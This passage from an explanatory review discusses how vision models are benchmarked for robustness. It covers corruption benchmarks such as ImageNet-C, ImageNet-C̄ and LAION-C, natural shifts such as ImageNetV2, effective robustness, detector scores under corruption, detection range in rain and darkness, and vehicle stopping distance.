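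Improvements that depend on similarity may not extend to unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns. They called the new set ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained model would have about the same error on both sets, and they finalized the selection before looking at results for any special training method. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50, not divided by AlexNet's.

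| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over ordinary training, old and new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which mixes many kinds of alteration, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps about 60% of its advantage and Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. The gains for DeepAugment with AugMix are less certain because Mintun and colleagues used a ready-made model with different training settings.

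The new corruptions are unlikely to be simply harder than those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation. These models' errors on the new set ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C.

The new score is also sensitive to the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2%, close to the 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues compare ImageNet-C's list of 15 corruptions to a data set with only 15 examples, which is easy to overfit. They recommend holding out some dissimilar corruptions for a final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 to be used for this.

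Work on single corruptions also suggests that gains often fail to carry over to other corruptions. *AR2* (2025) describes a method that repairs a network for one corruption at a time. The repair preserved or improved robustness to another ImageNet-C corruption in 138 of 210 cases and reduced it in the other 72. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a noise-removal filter to images before classification. This raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also blurred fine details in images that had no noise.

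A model can also get a better score by adapting to the test images. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) reached an mCE of 22.0 this way in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*. Their method trains the model further on corrupted images, using its own answers as labels, so it needs no correct labels. This is sensible for a factory camera under constant lighting, where the model has time to adjust, but less realistic when conditions change unpredictably. The resulting mCE isn't comparable with that of a model that stays fixed.

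### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores have improved greatly since the first tests. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) measured many models with the same software. The best, BEiTv2-L, had an mCE of 28.6 and a relative mCE of 29.7. It correctly classified 87.4% of clean images and 77.8% of corrupted ones, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 37 for the original ResNet-50. Relative mCE, which barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, has since fallen by more than two thirds.

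Wang and colleagues also tested two large models trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet. ConvNeXt-L had the higher clean accuracy (86.3% against 84.4%), but ViT-L/16 had the better mCE (39.7 against 47.1).

*DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 on ImageNet-C for a network with 7 billion parameters that learned from images without labels. This was the best result among nine models, ahead of PEcore at 22.7. The results table does not name the measure, which is presumably mCE. SigLIP 2 did worse, at 30.0, although it was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images.

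Not all recent models do so well. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an average accuracy of 25.7% over the 15 corruptions for CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP's accuracy ranged from 13.0% with Gaussian noise to 55.0% with altered brightness. Studies of adaptation often use only the highest severity, which might partly explain the low average.

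Published scores are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Wang and colleagues complain that many papers don't report mCE at all. Other papers use the name for different measures. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) reports an "mCE" over 19 corruptions, including the extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich meant for tuning. It also subtracts the clean error rate from this figure, which makes sense only if the figure is an ordinary error rate and not a ratio to AlexNet's errors. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses the name for an average over four corrupted test sets, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the corruption often hides the object. There are good reasons to use more test sets or to drop unrecognisable images, but the resulting scores should not be ranked together.

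### Do web images already contain the corruptions?

Many current models learn from billions of web images, many of which are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar conditions. They easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, by searching for the names of the corruptions and related terms. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in the features that a neural network extracts from them. The distance from the LAION images was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, their own set of more unusual distortions.

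This evidence shows that the training data include similar images, but not how much these images contribute to the scores. Measuring their contribution would require training the same model with and without them. Training on web images is evidently not enough for a good score. Wang and colleagues measured an mCE of 48.3 for a ViT-L/14 pretrained on two billion LAION images, considerably worse than the 39.7 for a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-21k. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't refute Li and colleagues' argument.

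### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed six distortions that would be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal pieces of the image and its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers pastes on patches from other photographs.
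- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares lighter and darker.

Each distortion has five levels. Li and colleagues also reduced the 1,000 ImageNet classes to 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people could take the same test. Nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

The best of the 58 vision models, a version of EVA, classified 67.5% of the distorted images correctly. The best human score was 55.2%, and the human average was 47.0%. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Guessing would give about 6%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a sample of the images.

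Li and colleagues adjusted the highest level until either people or a standard model could only guess, so these percentages do not estimate how often a model would fail in use. The differences between models are more informative. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks gave similar rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.66), but about one pair of models in six changed order. A buyer comparing two models might therefore choose differently depending on the benchmark.

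The models' advantage over people also varies greatly by distortion. On the luminance checkerboard, the best model scored 98.6% and the best person 63.4%, but on mosaics the best person led 58.0% to 53.6%. With stickers, the best model led 53.4% to 35.7%, but at the highest level the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then rely on the visible background. A model that recognises a boat by a strip of water would be marked correct in this test but might miss a boat on a trailer.

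To check that the distorted images contain enough information to be classified, Li and colleagues trained one model on 336,000 other images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on the distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.6 points. The test is therefore solvable, but developers could overfit to it as easily as to ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images are public, so future web datasets may well include them.

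## Whether artificial corruptions predict performance on real photographs

Programs made every image in ImageNet-C and LAION-C by altering a clean photograph. Photographs taken in real use may differ from the test set in ways that no program imitates. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured how much accuracy models lose on new, unaltered photographs.

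They repeated the procedure behind the original ImageNet validation set as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr uploaded in about the same period, and paid online workers, who followed the original instructions, to pick out the images that showed the right class. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. These are some of the top-1 accuracies:

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
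|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (the best approach before convolutional networks such as AlexNet) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Most models lost 11 to 14 points. Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is about one point either way.

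Each extra point of accuracy on the old validation images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. This is evidence against another suspected problem, that models had overfitted to the old images because developers had tuned on them for years. If that had happened, the newest models should have gained the least on the new set. Recht and colleagues add that the result doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

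ImageNetV2's creators think the choice of photographs is the more likely cause of the models' lower accuracy on it. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class. This share averaged 0.71 for the original images and 0.73 for ImageNetV2. They also made a set of the most frequently picked images from the same pool of Flickr photographs, with an average share of 0.93. The models scored 2.1 points higher on that set than on the original images, but 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2. Both new sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet the 14-point difference between them is about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the tested neural networks that came after AlexNet.

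### The line between old and new scores

Although all the models lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, their order hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could predict the new score from the old one with a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

A model with 80% on the original images should get 68.6% on the new ones, and a model with 60% should get 46.4%.

To show how such a line could arise, Recht and colleagues give each image a difficulty and each model a skill. The more a model's skill exceeds an image's difficulty, the more likely it is to classify the image correctly. If the difficulties in each test set follow a bell curve, then

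$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u\cdot\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}) + v$$

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The slope *u* depends on how much the difficulty varies within each set, and *v* on how much harder the new images are on average. If the new images are harder but equally varied, *u* is 1. With *v* = −0.35, a model at 80% falls to 69% and a model at 60% falls to 46%, almost exactly as the straight line predicts. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true explanation, and they could not say what makes the new images harder.

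In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. They measured how well a line fits by R², the share of the variation in the shifted scores that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2, 0.984 for 162 models that classify satellite images from later years, and 0.990 for 790 models on CIFAR-10 with artificial fog. A fog test would therefore have added very little information beyond those 790 models' clean scores.

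The pattern has exceptions that matter for safety. The relation was much less regular with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues also tested models on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models must recognise tumours, using slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better clean scores do worse on shifted data.

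### Effective robustness

If clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy so well, a better score on shifted photographs may just mean that the model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract the score that the line predicts. They call the remainder effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

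Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and *β* is the shifted accuracy predicted by a line fitted to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues fit the line after converting each accuracy *x* to its logit, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which has much the same effect as Φ⁻¹.

They compare two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard images and 75% on the shifted ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. We can predict each model's accuracy on the shifted images by drawing a line through the results of AlexNet and PNASNet in the table above. On the logit scale, the line has a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of −0.48. For model A, the logit of 0.80 is 1.39, the line gives 0.91 × 1.39 − 0.48 = 0.78, and converting back gives a predicted accuracy of 68.6%. Model A's effective robustness is therefore 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. For model B,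 the prediction is 82.0%, so its effective robustness is −6.0 points, even though it classifies slightly more of the shifted images correctly than model A.

A buyer would still be better off with model B on both sets of images. Taori and colleagues recognise that effective robustness alone does not make a method useful, so they also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images when a developer applies the method to a given model. Adversarial training shows why both measures are needed. In one test, models had to classify the most difficult frame among near-identical neighbours in a video. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points. The training had reduced accuracy on ordinary frames so much that the models also became less accurate on the difficult ones.

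### Little carry-over to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or data augmentation, and 30 were trained on much more data than usual. The conditions included image corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts, which use only unaltered images. For four of the natural shifts, the table gives the correlation between effective robustness and robustness to corruptions, and between effective robustness and robustness to attacks. A correlation of 1 would mean the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean there is no linear relation.

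| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (R², the squared correlation). Several models were very robust to corruptions but had little or no effective robustness on the new photographs.

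The correlations for video frames are considerably higher. This might be partly because video frames, like many corrupted images, are often blurred or compressed. On YTBB-Robust, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3, so the method helped there. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open and note that such gains were not consistent across the natural shifts. Another exception is ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. DeepAugment with AugMix, which also did well on ImageNet-C, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

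Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but it helped very little on ImageNetV2. One model trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points of accuracy there instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, meaning its accuracy was slightly lower than expected.

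### Real fog, snow and darkness

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. The usual score is mean IoU (mIoU), the IoU averaged over the classes. All their models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany.

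They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images at the middle severity. They then tested the same models on ACDC, a set of similar street scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The correlations between artificial and real scores were as follows:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
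| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A model's score on its worst corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score across corruptions did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to photograph adverse conditions.

That claim is too strong, given the results for fog and night. Artificial frost, which is a picture of frost laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Changing an image's brightness does not add the headlights, glare and deep shadows of a night scene. The correlation coefficients are also uncertain. The list of models contains 26 combinations of network designs trained on Cityscapes. If the comparison included all 26, a 95% confidence interval for the fog correlation would run from about −0.04 to 0.65, so the true value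 could be close to zero.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from the same university group, repeats the comparison and again finds a strong correlation for the average of the corruptions but weak correlations for fog and brightness. It uses the same two data sets, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from what each group correlated. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy from the scores on real photographs, while Agnihotri and colleagues used the raw mIoU. Four imaginary models show how much this can matter:

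| Model | Clean score | Artificial fog | Real fog | Loss in artificial fog | Loss in real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 46 | 40 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 46 | 10 | 24 |
| 4 | 80 | 66 | 56 | 14 | 24 |

The correlation between the scores in artificial and real fog is 0.96, but the correlation between the losses in score is exactly 0. The scores rise together only because the later models are better at everything. Agnihotri and colleagues tested models ranging from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), so differences in general ability probably account for part of their figure of 0.759. They do not report that figure with the effect of the clean score removed.

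Taori and colleagues also studied a different task, classification, but that can't be the whole explanation, because another test of classifiers found fairly high correlations too. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) compared 21 ImageNet models by their drop in accuracy from clean to altered images. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and spatial changes, so that training on one corruption tended to help with others in its category. Then they drew thousands of random sets of corruptions and correlated the models' drops on each set with their drops on natural shifts.

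With six corruptions from only two categories, the average correlation was 0.69 for ImageNetV2 and 0.70 for ObjectNet. With one corruption from each of the six categories, it rose to 0.75 and 0.76, and with three from each it was 0.79 and 0.80. Varied corruptions are therefore a better proxy for performance on these two datasets than similar ones. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the clean accuracies were comparable, but their models range from ResNet-18 to a far larger ResNeXt, so differences in general ability may also have raised the correlations.

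The datasets also differ in the kind of shift they contain. ACDC shows streets like those in Cityscapes in other weather and light, and several of the corruptions were designed to imitate such conditions. ImageNetV2 has no particular weather, noise or blur to imitate. ObjectNet varies the viewpoint and background, which adding noise to an image does not change. Performance on images with artificial snow probably doesn't predict whether a model recognises a chair lying on its side.

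Finally, the choice of models affects how informative the artificial test is. The correlation that Taori and colleagues report for ImageNetV2 covers only models with special training or extra data, and some of these models had been trained on the same kinds of change that the test uses. Such training can raise the artificial score without a matching gain on real photographs, just as Patch Gaussian did better on ImageNet-C than on the new corruptions of Mintun and colleagues. The segmentation models, by contrast, differed mainly in design and size. A corruption score is probably more trustworthy when nobody has trained for it. The two studies differ in all these respects, so their results alone do not show which difference matters most.

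### Ranking models and predicting failures

Even if scores on artificial and real corruptions were perfectly correlated, an operator could not tell from the correlation how often a model fails. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 in artificial fog and 30, 25 and 20 in real fog. The correlation is 1 and the same model is best in both tests, but an operator who took the artificial scores literally would expect twice the real performance.

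The replication of ImageNet has the same problem with real photographs. PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original images, came third on ImageNetV2 with almost the same score as the leader, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, or 63% more mistakes. On the Flickr images picked most often, the average model made fewer mistakes than on the original set. In both cases, the new scores followed a linear trend with the old ones, but the line was in a different place each time and could be found only by testing models on new photographs.

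Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they call the corruptions a reliable proxy for "relative analysis". Their coefficients support using artificial corruptions to discard clearly weak models before an expensive road test, but not claims such as "this model will miss 2% of pedestrians in fog". *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* illustrates the difference with InternImage, which withstood corruption better than the other segmentation models but still performed a good deal worse than it did on clean images.

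A tester could run several models on both artificial and real fog, fit a line to their scores, and use it to predict a new model's performance in real fog from its artificial score. This works only if the new model follows the same line, and the results from Camelyon17 show that models can depart from a line by tens of points. The estimate would also apply only to fog like that in the real photographs, and the operator would still need to know how often such fog occurs.

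### When the training data are unknown

Measuring effective robustness requires knowing which data are ordinary for a model and which are shifted. This was easy when nearly all models were trained on ImageNet. But CLIP, which OpenAI trained on data from the web, is much more accurate on shifted versions of ImageNet than its ImageNet score predicts.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this to the training data. Training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images can't be the reason. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also points to the training data. CLIP models trained on ImageNet photographs and their captions had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets, while CLIP models trained on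 large web collections were the most robust. No web source was best on every test in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), which compared six. Shutterstock images gave the best accuracy on sketches, and RedCaps images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the apparent advantage can depend on which test set counts as ordinary. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when they predicted ImageNetV2 scores from accuracy on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when they used accuracy on YFCC images instead. A model scores relatively poorly on images from an unfamiliar source,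 so the line predicts a low score on ImageNetV2, which the model easily exceeds.

Their remedy is to predict the shifted score from the accuracies *x* and *y* on both ordinary test sets:

$$\beta(x,y)=\text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

The function expit converts a logit back into an accuracy, and the two weights and *b* come from a fit to the results of many models. In a comparison of models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points on a new CIFAR-like test set when the formula used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, but 0.56 points when it also used ImageNet accuracy. The gains of CLIP-like models also shrank under this method. The method requires a test set that resembles each model's training data, so it works only when those data are known.

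A more basic problem with sketches is that they are not shifted images for a model that has learned from many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained one CLIP model on natural photographs from LAION and another on renditions, such as drawings. When tested on sketches and other renditions, the model trained on photographs had effective robustness much closer to an ordinary ImageNet model's than the model trained on renditions did. In 2025, Li and colleagues easily found blurred and noisy pictures in LAION, so corruption tests have the same weakness.

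Researchers can search LAION because it is public. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, outsiders have to trust the company's own analysis of how much those data overlap with the test sets. Buyers of such a model can test it on photographs of the site where they plan to use it, taken after the model's release. Those photographs cannot be in the training data, although many similar ones may be.

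## Detecting road users in rain, snow and darkness

Photographs of every road in all weather are hard to collect, so developers of driving systems also test on artificially corrupted images. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, each at five severities, to test object detectors. They rewrote the corruption code to handle images of any size and shape, then applied it to the everyday photographs in Pascal VOC and COCO and the street scenes in Cityscapes.

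### Two averages for detectors

Michaelis and colleagues use two scores, mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC):

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}\qquad\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here *P* is the detector's average precision for corruption *c* at severity *s*, so higher is better. On Pascal, a box counts as a hit at an IoU of 0.5. On the other two collections, *P* is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. These were some of the results in 2019:

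| Test images | Detector | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | Faster R-CNN | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |
| Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |

Hybrid Task Cascade was the best detector of its time, but these performance losses do not describe current products. Faster R-CNN's performance dropped most on the street scenes, which contain many small objects.

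Since rPC is 1 minus the relative loss, it can mislead in the same way. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a larger network, its clean score on COCO rose to 41.3 and its mPC to 23.4. Corruption still lowered its score by about 18 points, but rPC rose from 50.2% to 56.6%. When they trained Faster R-CNN on images repainted in the styles of various paintings, its rPC was 65.6%, but its mPC was only 14.1 because its clean score had fallen to 21.5. Of the three training sets, the combination of original and repainted images gave the best mPC, 20.4. Their leaderboard, *Robust Detection Benchmark*, sensibly ranks detectors by mPC.

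To check their results on artificially corrupted images, Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. It scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road, so the rain score is weak evidence that the detector works well in falling rain. A version trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. In the densest simulated fog on Cityscapes, which lets through only 37% of the light from an object 50 metres away, the score fell from 36.4 to 18.7.

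Training on both kinds of image improved the score in all these adverse conditions, and Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to artificial corruptions is connected to robustness in natural conditions. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one detector design trained in three ways. Training on repainted images alone raised rPC on all three corrupted collections but lowered it slightly at night, from 71.7% to 70.0%.

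### The severity at which a model stops being useful

Both averages mix mild conditions with severe ones. Suppose detectors D and E each score 40 on clean images and have these scores in artificial rain:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| E | 30 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 25 |

D and E both have an mPC of 25 and an rPC of 62.5%. D is unaffected by moderate rain but detects almost nothing in heavy rain, while E gets gradually worse as the rain gets heavier.

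Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, proposed an indicator that would separate the two. They study virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as tyre temperature, from the readings of other sensors. Their baseline crossing severity is the lowest severity at which the model does no better than a naive predictor that always gives the average of the training data:

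$$s_{\text{cross}}=\min_{d,\,c}\;\min\big\{s:\text{RMSE}_{d,c,s}\ge\text{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}\big\}$$

The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical error. The formula takes the minimum over every failure type *d* and sensor *c*, so the worst combination determines the result.

A detector has no obvious "average answer", but a buyer could compare it with a simpler system. If a basic radar scores 15 in any weather, D's crossing severity in rain is 4, and E never crosses the radar's score. If D also scored 10 in the mildest snow, its crossing severity over both conditions would be 1, however well it did in light rain.

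Brandt and colleagues tested nine models on nine data sets with ten types of sensor failure, at severities from 0.05 to 1. For tyre temperature, XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, had the lowest average error under corruption, only 19% above its error on clean data. Yet its crossing severity for tyre temperature was 0.05, the mildest setting tested.

That figure is hard to interpret because the effect of a severity of 0.05 depends on the type of failure. A constant offset of that severity shifts the reading by only 0.15 standard deviations, but a stuck sensor stays at one reading whatever the severity, so the model loses that sensor completely. A crossing at 0.05 may therefore mean only that the model can't do without one of its inputs. Brandt and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the nine models on this indicator (p = 0.187), although they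 did find significant differences in mPC and rPC.

### How far ahead a detector is reliable

A car must detect a pedestrian reliably while there is still room to brake, but neither average precision nor mPC depends explicitly on distance. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose an indicator of the same name (PCD), measured in metres. It is the farthest distance at which a detection is good enough with a required probability.

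Jiang and colleagues first score each video frame by multiplying the IoU of the predicted box by the detector's confidence. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.72. The scores fall with distance and often fluctuate. To model the mean score, they fit a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, with a penalty for sharp bends.

The next step is to measure how far the scores scatter around the curve. A statistical test searches for a distance at which the variance changes abruptly. If there is one, the procedure splits the data there and tests both parts again, until it finds no more changes. For the detector Grounding DINO, on an approach to a car in clear daylight, the variance changed at 29 and 155 metres. Each of the three resulting segments has its own standard deviation *σ*. In simulations, the procedure was accurate when there were fewer than four changes,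 but it reported four or five for some detectors in the rain.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the scores at each distance *x* follow a bell curve with mean *μ*(*x*). With a quality threshold *t* and a required probability *p*, this gives

$$\text{PCD}=\max\left\{x:\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-t}{\sigma(x)}\right)>p\right\}$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the mean score falls steadily from 1 at the bumper to 0 at 100 metres, and the quality threshold is 0.5. The reliable range for a steady and an erratic detector is then:

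| Required probability | *σ* = 0.1 | *σ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37 m | 24 m |
| 50% | 50 m | 50 m |
| 30% | 55 m | 60 m |

When the required probability is 90%, the erratic detector loses 13 metres of range, as it should. At 50%, the scatter makes no difference, because the mean score only has to exceed the threshold. Below 50%, the erratic detector gets the longer range, because large fluctuations occasionally lift a poor score over the threshold. Jiang and colleagues suggest values of 0.1 to 0.3 for both thresholds in emergency braking for pedestrians, where early detection matters more than precision, but a probability threshold that low favours the erratic detector. A developer who wants to measure stability should require a probability well above 50%.

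PCD is also defined as the farthest distance that meets the condition, even if the detector fails at a nearer one. A detector that is reliable at 60 metres but not between 30 and 40 metres would still have a PCD of at least 60 metres.

To test the indicator, Jiang and colleagues recorded 1,231 images on a test track in Virginia, at distances of 4 to 250 metres from a red car and a dummy pedestrian. Towers beside the track produced the rain. The paper gives the rate as 64 mm per hour in one place and as 20 and 40 mm in another. The table shows the average PCD (aPCD) for the car in metres, which is the mean over a range of both thresholds:

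| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Deformable DETR had the longest detection range on a clear day and by far the shortest on a rainy night. GLIP had the shortest range in both daytime conditions and the longest on the unlit rainy night. Choosing a detector by its clear-weather range would therefore have meant choosing the worst one for that night. There were no recordings from a dry night, so it isn't known how much range the detectors would lose in darkness without rain.

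For the dummy pedestrian, the aPCD was between 3 and 35 metres. Streetlights shortened it for all five detectors, though they lengthened it for the car in four cases out of five. A test with one dummy on one track is too little evidence to conclude that streetlights make pedestrians harder to detect. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho to keep off the rain, and the poncho created a halo that made the dummy easier to see.

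Average precision also fell sharply in bad conditions. For Deformable DETR detecting the car at an IoU of 0.5, it fell from 0.95 on a clear day to 0.13 on a rainy night. Some detectors ranked differently under the two measures. On the unlit rainy night, DyHead had a higher average precision than GLIP (0.36 against 0.29) but a much lower aPCD. Jiang and colleagues attribute GLIP's longer range to higher and steadier scores and to fewer complete failures beyond 200 metres.

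Part of such a difference may come from how high each detector's confidence values tend to be. Halving all of a detector's confidence values would shrink the PCD but leave the boxes, their order and the average precision unchanged. Comparisons between detectors would be fairer if a confidence of 0.8 meant the same chance of being right for all of them.

### Recognising a stop sign in time

Whether a range of 30 metres is enough depends on the speed and the road. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, therefore compare detection with stopping distance. Their study, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses this formula for the stopping distance in metres:

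$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f}$$

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* is the reaction time in seconds and *f* is the friction of the road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 13.4 + 37.3 = 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25).

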